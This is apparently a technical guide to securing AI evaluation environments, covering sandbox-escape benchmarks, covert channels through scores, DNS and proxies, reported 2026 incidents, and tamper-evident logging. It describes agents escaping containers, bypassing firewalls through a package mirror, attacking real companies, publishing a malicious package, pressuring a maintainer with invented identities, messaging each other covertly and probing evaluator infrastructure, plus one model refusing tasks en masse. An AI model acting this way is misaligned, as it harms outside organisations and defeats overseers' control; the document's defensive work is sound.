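| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
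|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 6 of 18 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% | 10 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% | 14 of 18 |
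| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% | 14 of 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% | 18 of 18 |

The first four models had a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the last four had 100 million. Success generally rose with the budget, so part of the improvement comes from the extra tokens. The paper's main text reports no success for Opus 4.5 at level 5, but its full results show a 14% success rate, all from one task.

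At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each solved the same three tasks in at least four of five attempts and never solved the other four. Whether they escaped depended mainly on which weakness was present, so these percentages are not the chance of escape from a typical container. An operator whose container has one of the three weaknesses they exploited should expect these models to escape almost every time, well above the 41% average. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an agent could try often.

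The levels predict the models' results poorly. GPT-5.4 Pro succeeded in nearly half its attempts at level 5 and none at level 4, though level 4 has only two tasks. The time a human expert needs appears to be a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model.

A low score can also reflect unwillingness. GPT-5.2 stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts, and it often asked for proof of authorisation. The fact that it scored lower than GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that it is less able to escape.

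The newest models, by contrast, often failed because the sandbox stopped responding while they were attacking it. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts. Marchand and colleagues identified 75 such crashes across the newer models, 18 of which disabled the whole virtual machine. On a host where many containers share one kernel, a crash that severe could end every other task. This is another reason to give each task its own virtual machine, even if escape seems unlikely.

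During development, models found four ways to reach the file that the benchmark's designers had not intended. Two relied on default login credentials in the virtual machine, and two used a different kernel flaw from the one in the task. The designers closed these routes and now check how each successful agent got out.

SandboxEscapeBench uses only publicly known weaknesses, so it measures whether a model can find and use a documented flaw. It does not measure the discovery of new flaws, escape from a virtual machine, or attacks through the processor's timing. UK AISI also keeps a private set of tasks. The agents faced no monitoring and had explicit permission to escape, which probably makes the escape rates higher than in a defended system. But they had no web search or long-term memory, and a better-equipped agent might do better.

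For the laboratory in the example, the results are a strong argument against relying on a container alone. They are much weaker evidence about a fully patched container with no excess privileges, which has none of the weaknesses in the benchmark. But an operator can rarely be certain of having such a container.

### Testing a sandbox from the inside

An operator can check a sandbox by running hostile code in it before the evaluation. *SandboxEval* (2025) is a collection of tests for this purpose, based on what real malicious programs do. For example, the tests try to explore the file system and read details of the machine. Rashidi describes their use on an open-source framework for AI safety evaluations to check for data leaks, unauthorised changes to files and unwanted network access.

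SandboxEval tests the environment that runs the evaluation, whereas SandboxEscapeBench tests the model's ability to escape. A laboratory could include tests like SandboxEval's in its launcher's checks and compare the results with the sandbox policy. If the policy says that the code cannot read the host's files, the matching test should fail to read one. This would catch mistakes that a reviewer cannot see in a settings file, such as an option that the container software ignores. Passing the tests does not rule out attacks that they don't cover.

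Some of the tests in SandboxEval look for information that seems harmless, such as environment variables, the named settings that programs inherit from the system. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports how much an agent can infer from such details. The institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its sandboxes and asked it to find out how and why it was there. At first, the agent could reach nothing outside the sandbox except internal relays to language models.

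OpenClaw identified the institute from domain names in the network settings and security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's settings, and it worked out the cloud provider from hardware identifiers. One request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, and OpenClaw used them to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research.

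After each round, the institute removed or hid some of the information, but the agent repeatedly found another way to recover it. When a new relay hid the institute's internal addresses, the agent bypassed the relay, connected directly to external services and again found the institute's name in their certificates.

The agent did all of this without escaping, but it was following an explicit instruction, so the study shows what information was available, not how often an agent would look for it. Even so, an agent that knows who is testing it may include an employee's name in a request to an outside website, or behave better than it would for a customer. In the 500-task example, an agent that recognises the laboratory's test machines might resist attacks more carefully there, and the published 92% would overstate its resistance in ordinary use.

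Removing every clue may not hide the test, because an unusually empty machine also suggests one. The laboratory can still use neutral machine names and invented usernames, and give each run access to only the model it needs. Limiting access this way should prevent a single request from revealing a thousand other models.

### Secrets in the scores

A sandbox needs at least one opening, because the operator has to get a result out. The opening is a risk when test code can read private material, such as a laboratory's unpublished model weights or a hospital's records, and the result goes to the people who wrote the code. A dishonest author could write the code so that its scores encode part of the private material.

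The number of possible results sets an upper limit on how much they can carry. If a program returns n scores and each has k possible values, there are kⁿ possible combinations, and the limit in bits is

C = n × log₂(k)

If a run returns 1,000 whole-number scores from 0 to 100, each score has 101 possible values, so together they can carry at most 1,000 × log₂(101), or about 6,658 bits (832 bytes). That is enough for 26 secret keys of 256 bits each, but far too little for a large model's weights. Copying 100 gigabytes at this rate would take about 120 million runs.

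The limit is the most a dishonest scorer could leak. An honest scorer leaks much less, because the tested system's performance determines its scores. A dishonest scorer could leak information without producing strange results. If it kept the tens digit of each two-digit score and used only the last digit to carry information, 1,000 scores could carry about 3,322 bits, and every score would be within nine points of its true value.

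Scores are often the smallest part of what leaves the sandbox. Inspect allows a single command to output 10 MB, or 80 million bits, which is about 12,000 times the limit for the scores. Error messages, file names and running times can also carry information. METR terminates one type of virtual machine after it has moved about 8 GiB in and out, which could stop someone from copying a very large model but not a password.

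#### Reducing what the result can carry

The most effective remedy is to release fewer numbers. If the 500 tasks involved private data, the laboratory could choose between these forms of result:

| What the laboratory releases | Upper limit | What the red team can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure for each task | 500 bits | Why an attack succeeded |
| Totals for ten fixed groups of 50 tasks | 57 bits | Which attacks succeeded |
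| One total out of 500 | 9 bits | Which kinds of attack worked |

Even one success-or-failure result per task is enough to carry a 256-bit key. Reporting only the total is much safer, but the limit on what it can carry applies to each run. The example approval record permits three trial runs and one final run, so the four totals together could carry about 36 bits.

These limits hold only if the result has a fixed format. The laboratory should decide the number of values, their order and their precision before the run. It should replace detailed error messages with a short list of codes and withhold exact running times. Someone other than the test author must write the code that adds up the totals, and that code should run outside the test code's sandbox.

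A person can then review the output before release. This works well for text, where a reviewer may notice a customer's name or a block of unexplained characters, but poorly for numbers, because nobody can tell by looking whether a score of 73 should have been 78. Review can therefore supplement a limit on the output but cannot replace it. It also delays the result and requires a reviewer who has permission to see the private material.

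These remedies make mistakes harder to find. A red team that sees only a total of 460 out of 500 cannot discover that task 417 has a broken attack program or that the scorer misread a result. Kirgis and colleagues argue that credible evaluation of agents requires log analysis, but these remedies keep the logs from the people who understand the tests best. A compromise is to let the red team debug its code on invented data with full logs, then run the same approved code on the private data and release only totals. If the totals look wrong, an independent reviewer can examine the full log on the laboratory's premises.

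The laboratory doesn't need these restrictions when everything in the sandbox is invented, like the invoices and the password in the 500 tasks. It can then give the red team complete transcripts, after removing details like those OpenClaw found about its staff and systems.

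## Cutting test code off from outside networks

Limiting the size of a result achieves little if test code can connect to the internet itself. The code could then send private data anywhere, download the answers or attack computers unrelated to the evaluation. Agents attacked outside computers in several evaluations in 2026, and the organisations running those evaluations have published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

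### The openings in a closed network

Egress is the network traffic that leaves a sandbox. Operators usually control it by denying it by default, which means a firewall drops all traffic they have not expressly allowed. The firewall should run outside the sandbox, on the host or a separate gateway, because code that gains administrator rights inside the sandbox could switch off a firewall there. The operator then allows the few connections that the tasks require, each of which is a possible escape route for the code.

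The connection to the model has to stay open because the agent cannot act without it. In Inspect, the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox does not need this connection. A scaffold that runs inside the sandbox needs a relay that forwards requests to the model and blocks everything else. The relay should hold the access key, accept requests only for the model in the manifest and turn off any extra tools that the provider offers. If those tools stay on, an agent with no internet connection of its own may still receive web search results, as happened in SaltBench.

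Name lookups are easier to overlook. Programs usually refer to a machine by a name, such as example.com, and look up its numerical address through a Domain Name System (DNS) server. If that server does not have the address, it forwards the query, eventually to a server that the domain's owner controls. A program with no other connection can therefore send out a secret by putting it in the name it looks up, and it can receive a message in the reply. A name can have about 250 characters, enough for a 256-bit key. A closed environment should have its own DNS server, which resolves only the names of machines in the test and never forwards queries.

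Many coding tasks also require the agent to install software. A package mirror is a server on the operator's network that supplies packages, so the sandbox does not have to contact a public registry. Some mirrors hold a fixed copy of the packages and need no internet connection. Others download each package the first time somebody requests it. This is more convenient, but it requires the mirror to have internet access, and any agent that takes control of the mirror gets that access too.

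If a task needs the web, the operator can provide a proxy, a server that makes web requests on a program's behalf and refuses any destination not on a short list. The list does not restrict what a request carries, so an agent can publish material on any listed site that accepts public contributions. Blocking uploads does not fully solve this, because a web address can itself contain a message. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that passed notes to each other during training by writing them into web addresses that appeared on a shared page.

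The 500-task evaluation needs very little network access. Its example manifest allows access only to the model relay, so the red team would have to add the simulated mail server to the network policy before the reviewer signs.

### Environments that were not offline

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500.

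All six runs used environments from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The model had to break into another machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

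In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs and attacked the real company instead, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In another scenario, a document told employees to install a software package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name in a real public registry, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. In a third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one and broke into a company's web application.

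The false statement in the prompt probably contributed to all three incidents, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year 2026. But an accurate prompt might not have been enough to prevent the incidents. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that its target was real, and it never stopped for that reason. The research model did stop when it realised the system it had entered was unconnected to the test.

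Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs with internet access, which the company found while collecting transcripts for an outside review in August. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner built all four evaluations.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a postmortem from August 2026, says the clash between the scenario's fictional name and a real domain affected a few of its customers, without naming them. Irregular had checked the name when it built the scenario but missed the domain, which was not widely known. The instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation.

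Irregular's explanation attributes the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic describes three, and only one of those involved a clash of names. A better name check would not have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing a package or the research model from scanning the internet. The open connection is the cause common to all three, and the postmortem does not explain how it came to be open.

Irregular also argues that such incidents are hard to detect, because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and a security test is full of activity that looks like an attack. This argument is fair for transcripts but much less convincing for network traffic, because in an environment that should be offline, any connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever its purpose.

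### How OpenAI's agents got out of isolation

A better check of the settings might have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environments. But OpenAI's agents defeated existing controls before breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access but could install software from a package mirror that downloaded packages on request. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's firewall blocked it. The agent then got around the block by using a flaw in the mirror to send requests through it.

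The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used these credentials and several more flaws to run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and to download four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The mirror also broke the isolation between runs, because all the agents used it and learned to leave each other messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. METR thinks the attack was mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained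 them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the events of 7 to 13 July. They did not examine earlier events or verify OpenAI's report, so the account of what OpenAI knew before July comes from OpenAI alone. By that account, OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. Agents first reached the internet through the mirror in late May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the mirror to send messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The mirror crashed on 4 July under the agents' traffic. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed its security evaluations on 7 July. Within a day, agents had reached the internet through a different flaw.

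A network failure can also undermine the approved code. In one episode, an agent that had gained control of the mirror replaced a stored container image with its own version, in an attempt to get OpenAI's system to start it later as the target of the agent's task. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the replacement. A launcher that checks every image against its digest would not have started it.

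### Internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models in July 2026. The institute had deliberately left its network open, so the agents could download tools from the internet. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

Agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

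Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, far above Anthropic's one in 23,500, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's total covers many different tests, while the institute ran one hard challenge repeatedly. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the task to succeed.

No agent tried to break out of the institute's sandbox, and none needed to, since the sandbox allowed internet access. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and it now requires a specific justification before anyone grants internet access.

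OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners, one of which was evidently the institute, had found incidents with its models. A brief notice by the developer and a full report by the tester may therefore describe the same event, in which case adding up the public disclosures would overstate the number of incidents.

### Later cases at OpenAI

OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, but in September another agent bypassed them using DNS lookups. This happened during training, in a sandbox that resembled one for an evaluation. The agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a search tool and a stored collection of web pages. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the search tool returned irrelevant results, and the agent tried to query other search engines directly. When those requests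 failed, it found a gap in the DNS filter and reached a public chatbot.

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had contacted outside services through DNS. Some alerts had been given too low a priority. In some cases, OpenAI's review process had treated an agent as not having reached the outside because it failed to get the information it wanted, even though its requests had left the sandbox. OpenAI now limits DNS lookups to a short list of domains and record types and blocks this route at two independent levels.

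*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) covers a November disclosure about a research model whose proxy had stopped working. The model wrote its own network code and probed cloud services in an attempt to reach the internet. A proxy can block only the requests sent to it, so the firewall has to drop all traffic that bypasses the proxy. The harness should also pause a run when the proxy fails, because a broken tool gave the agents in both of these cases a reason to look for another route.

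OpenAI has since used its own models to attack its sandboxes. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. They found these after months of repairs, which suggests that operators should plan for further gaps.

### A connection test before every run

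Anthropic says that careful checks of every route to the internet before the evaluations began would have helped to reveal the problem in Irregular's environments. The launcher can do this automatically. Before the model receives a task, a small program inside the environment makes these attempts:

1. It tries to connect to a server that the operator has set up on the public internet for this purpose.
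2. It looks up an invented name in a domain that the operator owns.
3. It asks the proxy and the package mirror for an address that is not on their lists.
4. It tries to contact the sandbox of another run.
5. It sends a short request to the model relay.

The first four attempts must fail and the last must succeed. If any result is different, the launcher does not start the run.

The operator should judge the first two attempts by what reaches its outside server and DNS server, because a program in the sandbox may get no reply even though its request has left. OpenAI overlooked this with some of its alerts. If either server receives anything, the network is open. The successful request to the relay shows that the test program works, since a program that crashes at once would also fail to reach the internet.

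The test has to run on every machine that the agent might control. In Anthropic's cases, some of the open connections were on machines that Claude accessed as part of the exercise, so a test on only the agent's starting machine could have missed them. The launcher should repeat the test for every run, because a firewall rule may change between two runs of the same manifest. The operator should also run the test once in an environment with internet access, to confirm that it raises an alarm.

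This procedure would very probably have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environments. It would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, because OpenAI's firewall did block direct connections and the agents used previously unknown flaws in the mirror. The defence against that kind of escape is to leave the agent fewer services to attack. A mirror with a fixed set of packages and no internet connection cannot pass requests to the outside, even if an agent takes it over. Giving each run its own copy of the mirror also stops agents from using it to exchange messages.

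According to OpenAI's technical report, its high-risk runs can no longer reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a store of saved web pages that certain tasks need. One set of network controls surrounds the sandbox and an independent set surrounds the whole cluster of machines, so a single mistake should not open a route to the internet.

### Names that nobody can register

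Irregular now recommends checking fictional names again before each run, because people keep registering new domains. A simpler solution is to use names that nobody can register. Internet standards reserve the endings .test, .example and .invalid, so a fictional company at northfield.test cannot share its domain with a real one. If a request for that name leaks out of the sandbox, it cannot reach a real company's site.

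However, an agent may recognise the ending and conclude that it is in a test. If that matters, the operator can register an ordinary-looking domain and keep it for as long as the evaluation is in use. The environment's own DNS server would direct the name to the simulated target, and any leaked traffic would reach the operator's server.

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model could claim the package's name because nobody had registered it. Scenario authors should therefore check package names, email addresses, telephone numbers and account names as well as domains, and either own each one or provide a simulated service in which it exists.

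### Alerts and a stop switch

The organisations took very different lengths of time to notice that something was wrong:

| Incident | First known outside activity | When the operator noticed | When it stopped the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 23 July, from a search of old transcripts | The same day |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 July, after the mirror's repair | 19 July, from a security alert | 19–20 July |
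| UK AI Security Institute | 25 July | 28 July, from a security alert | Within an hour |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | After about 15 minutes | About two and a half hours later |

The institute was alerted by general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself. The institute is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions while an agent works. OpenAI has since installed a system that uses AI to read an agent's reasoning and actions. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI made that claim when it already knew what to look for.

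An alert is of little use without a way to stop the run. In September, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived, but the run continued for hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown system had failed. The operator should therefore try the stop switch during a trial run, as it does the connection test.

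The switch should first cut the sandbox's network and then freeze its virtual machine, which stops the harm and preserves the evidence. It has to work on many runs at once, because about 1,200 agents took part in the exchange of messages at OpenAI. OpenAI is building tools that can halt all runs of a particular task or type of agent.

The operator also needs a rule for doubtful cases, or staff may let a run continue, as OpenAI's did on 27 June. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A fast agent with an open connection can do a lot in 30 minutes, so a confirmed outside connection should stop the run automatically. The manifest should state in advance how the scorer treats stopped runs, as it does for time-outs.

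### Who is responsible for the boundary

In Anthropic's evaluations, one company wrote in the prompt that there was no internet access, and another built the network. Neither knew that the network didn't match the prompt. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations for a client, which leaves little time to sort out such a misunderstanding. It now plans to agree with its customers in writing on each test's setup and assumptions.

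A written agreement is more useful if it names one person responsible for the network boundary. That person should work for whichever party controls the firewall, since nobody else can correct a fault quickly. The client should receive the results of every connection test and be able to stop the run itself. In the 500-task example, the laboratory controls the machines, so the approval record could name a member of its security staff.

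The same person should check that the prompt matches the network. The safest method is to generate the prompt's sentence about internet access from the network policy in the manifest, so that the two cannot differ. The prompt should also list which systems the agent may attack. Anthropic thinks this alone might have kept Claude off the internet, but Opus 4.7's behaviour suggests that an operator should not depend on it.

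Naming one person responsible for the boundary matters within a single organisation too. OpenAI says an internal team saw agents exchanging messages in May, but the leaders who handled the mirror's failure in July did not know how significant this was. Such a person could have connected the two reports.

### Whether a closed network makes a test unrealistic

Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a security test without it may underestimate how much a model could help them. A developer could then release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. This is the best argument for open internet access during tests, and both Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute acted on it in good faith.

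However, much of what agents use the internet for is available without a live connection. The institute wanted its agents to download tools, and an operator can put those tools in the environment image or on a fixed mirror. Simulated services can replace email, a code-hosting site or a package registry. If Irregular's scenario had included a simulated registry, Mythos 5 could have published its package there, and the evaluators would have seen the same attack without it affecting 15 real systems.

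When a task requires web research, the operator can record websites in advance and serve the copies inside the sandbox. Recordings also make scores easier to interpret, because a live website may change between runs, as some of the sites in OSWorld did, and no manifest can fix its contents. A recording has a digest, so every agent sees the same pages and a reviewer can check them for leaked answers.

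Recordings contain only the pages that somebody saved, and a saved page cannot respond to a new search or a completed form. The agent in OpenAI's September incident had stored pages and a search tool that returned irrelevant results, and it went looking for the live internet. Tasks that an agent cannot complete seem to have a similar effect. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages to each other. Before closing the network, the operator should therefore confirm that a known solution to every task still works without outside access.

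Closed environments also take time and money to build. OpenAI says that raising security standards for its research systems has been very costly and caused delays. A small evaluator could not afford to simulate much of the internet, but it could share recordings and simulated services with other evaluators, as they already do with Inspect.

Some questions do require live access, such as whether an agent can find and use information published that morning. The operator can then open a proxy to a few named sites, have a person watch the run, and tell the agent that the systems it can reach are real. Tests of whether an agent would deceive strangers do not require live access. The maintainer who turned down the malicious code in the institute's test had not agreed to take part, and a simulated maintainer would have been fairer, even if the result was less realistic.

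## Recording the run so that others can check it

Once a run is over, outsiders can check the launcher, the sandbox and the firewall only through records made during the run. Without those records, they have to take the laboratory's word for the published 92%.

### What the record has to contain

An outsider should be able to work out which code ran, what it could access and how each task got its score. The table compares what this requires with Inspect's standard log, as described in Inspect's documentation.

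| Item | What an outsider can check with it | Inspect's standard log |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest digest | Whether the approved package ran | No field for it, but holds the source commit and package versions |
| Approval record | Whether the purpose, date and number of runs were within the approval | No field for it |
| Sandbox policy as applied | What the test code could reach | Type and configuration of the sandbox, but not the firewall around it |
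| Start and end times | When the run took place | Yes |
| Every model and tool call | What the agent did | Yes |
| Network attempts | Whether anything left the sandbox or tried to | No |
| Errors and restarts | Whether the operator repeated or dropped failed attempts | Yes |
| Raw outputs | Whether another scorer would reach the same result | Yes, within size limits |
| Score | Whether the published total is correct | Yes |
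| Later edits | Who changed a score, and why | Yes, with author and reason |

The operator can store the manifest digest and the approval record in the log's free-form metadata. Network attempts are harder to record because Inspect logs only the commands it passes into the sandbox and the output that comes back. A program in the sandbox can open connections that never appear in its output, so the operator has to record network attempts at the firewall and the DNS server.

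The record should also show the settings that took effect, which may differ from those in the manifest. In a case study of 6,390 transcripts from nine models, UK AISI had set reasoning to "high" for every model that offered it, but two models from one developer hardly reasoned. This would not have been visible in a log that only copied the settings file. For the same reason, the launcher should record the firewall's actual rules and the results of its connection test. In Anthropic's evaluations, models were told in the prompt that there was no internet access when there was.

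If a judge model does some of the grading, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the judge's logs as well as the tested model's. In the 500-task evaluation, the judge's log may be the only evidence of why a doubtful attack counted as a failure.

The record should include incomplete runs too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes removing them when preparing logs for analysis. This makes sense for a study of how agents behave, but the operator should keep the original logs and report how many runs it removed. Otherwise, a run in which the agent crashed its sandbox would disappear from the results.

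### Keeping the recorder away from the agent

Like the simulated mail server, the recorder has to run outside the sandbox, so that the agent cannot edit its log. Even in the virtual machine around the sandbox, the recorder may not be safe, since one of OpenAI's agents took control of such a machine in July 2026. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, also from July 2026, describes a model given a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but an agent that reached such infrastructure might find the evaluator's logs there.

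Several independent recorders are safer than one. The harness can record the conversation with the model, while the firewall records connections and the simulated mail server records messages. To hide that it leaked a password, an agent would have to alter every record that mentions it.

The recorder also needs its own credentials. The harness should hold a key that can add entries but cannot change or delete them, and the people who run evaluations should not be able to delete entries either. If the same key could also delete entries, an agent that took over the harness could remove the record of what it did, and an engineer could hide a bad run.

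These measures protect a log entry after it is written, but they do not make its contents true. If a program in the sandbox prints "all tests passed", the log proves only that the program printed those words.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. For each new entry, the recorder hashes the previous digest together with the entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

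Here eᵢ is entry i, and H and ‖ mean the same as in the formula for the manifest digest D. The starting value h₀ can be D, which ties the log to the approved package.

Suppose entry 40,000 shows that the agent sent the password, and somebody later edits it to show a harmless message. The edit changes that entry's digest and every digest after it, so anyone who kept the original final digest can see that it no longer matches.

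A hash chain reveals edits only if somebody outside the laboratory has a digest to compare. A laboratory with the only copy could edit an entry and recompute a chain of a million entries in seconds. It should send the latest digest to the red team and the reviewer every minute or so during the run. Once they have a digest, the laboratory can't rewrite earlier entries unnoticed. It could still cut off the end of the log, because a shortened chain is also valid. A closing entry with the total number of entries prevents this, provided the red team and the reviewer receive its digest.

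A chain is inconvenient when the laboratory wants to reveal one entry and keep the rest private. To check that entry against the final digest, an outsider would need every later entry too. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs. With eight entries and Lᵢ = H(eᵢ), the digest at the top, called the root, is

root = H( H( H(L₁ ‖ L₂) ‖ H(L₃ ‖ L₄) ) ‖ H( H(L₅ ‖ L₆) ‖ H(L₇ ‖ L₈) ) )

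To prove that e₃ is in the log, the laboratory reveals e₃ and three digests: L₄, H(L₁ ‖ L₂) and the digest of the whole right half. The outsider combines them and compares the result with the root. Doubling the number of entries adds one digest to the proof. If each of the 500 tasks produced about 2,100 entries, the log would have roughly 2²⁰ entries, or a little over a million. A proof for one entry would need 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

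Short entries need extra protection. If an entry said only "success" or "failure", an outsider could hash both words and see which one matched the recorded hash. The recorder prevents this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it.

A transparency log is a public log built on such a tree. Its operator publishes a new root as entries arrive, and another short proof shows that the new tree still contains everything in the old one. Web browsers already rely on these logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. A dishonest operator could show different roots to different people, so readers have to compare the roots they receive.

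Neither structure can show that an event is missing if it was never recorded. If the harness never writes down a failed attempt at task 212, the chain and the tree will still pass every check. The best way to find such gaps is to compare counts from different systems. For instance, if the hypervisor started 512 virtual machines for 500 tasks and the log shows three restarts, nine starts are unexplained. In the example, however, the laboratory controls the hypervisor, the firewall and the tested model, so the only outside count would come from the company that provides the judge model.

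### Registering runs before they start

An operator can also leave out whole runs. Suppose the laboratory runs the evaluation five times and publishes only the best score. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.3 points if the standard deviation is 2 points. The best of ten would be about 3.1 points above the mean, and the best of 20 about 3.7.

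A standard deviation of 2 points is plausible, since chance alone can produce up to about 2.2 points for an agent that averages 60% on 500 tasks. All five logs would be genuine and all five runs might match the manifest, but the published log would contain no evidence of the other four runs.

To expose dropped runs, the launcher can register each run before the model receives a task:

1. It adds an opening entry to a transparency log that an outside party operates. The entry gives the manifest digest, the run's number and its purpose, such as trial or final.
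2. It starts the run only after receiving proof that the entry is in the log.
3. When the run ends, it adds a closing entry with the score and the root digest of the run's own log, or the reason the run stopped early.

A reader who finds five opening entries for D can ask for five results. If an opening entry has no closing entry, the laboratory has to explain what happened. The approval record in the example permits four runs, so a fifth opening entry would show that the laboratory had exceeded that limit.

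The laboratory could still bypass the launcher and run the evaluation in secret. To make secret rehearsals less useful, the reviewer can send a random number after each registration, and the launcher can use it to set the task order. A log from before the registration would then almost certainly have the wrong order. But the laboratory could make several secret runs after the number arrives and keep the best one. Detecting those runs requires evidence from the machines, such as signed hardware statements.

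Registering a run records that it happened. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document, review and approve the experiments and a draft report before setting up the model for testing. This makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the scores.

Trying several settings on the same tasks and publishing the best result has a similar effect to publishing the best of several runs. The Network therefore advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one group of tasks and calculate the final score on another. Its rule of thumb is to reserve 20–30% of the tasks for the final score, which would be 100 to 150 of the 500. The margin of error for a 60% score would then grow from about 4 points to between 8 and 10. A red team with a small set of expensive tasks may therefore prefer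 to choose its settings using invented examples and keep all 500 tasks for the final run.

### Why reading a sample is not enough

Transcripts are cheap to store but take a long time to read. Many of those in UK AISI's case study had more than 10,000 words. If all 6,390 had 10,000 words, reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

A random sample is enough to find a common fault. UK AISI found that one of its nine models had refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. A sample of 20 would almost certainly include a refusal. The model's pass rate did not reveal the problem, because refusals and genuine failures are scored the same. The institute noticed an unusual cluster of transcripts about 800 messages long, in which 95% of the model's messages were apologies for not complying. The model usually entered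 these apologies into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

Rare events are a different matter. Anthropic found six runs with break-ins among 141,006. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes at least one of the six is

P ≈ 1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4.2%

For a 95% chance, a reviewer would have to read about 55,000 transcripts.

Choosing transcripts that look suspicious is more efficient. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successes that took very few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut. They also suggest reading attempts that hit an error or came close to a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

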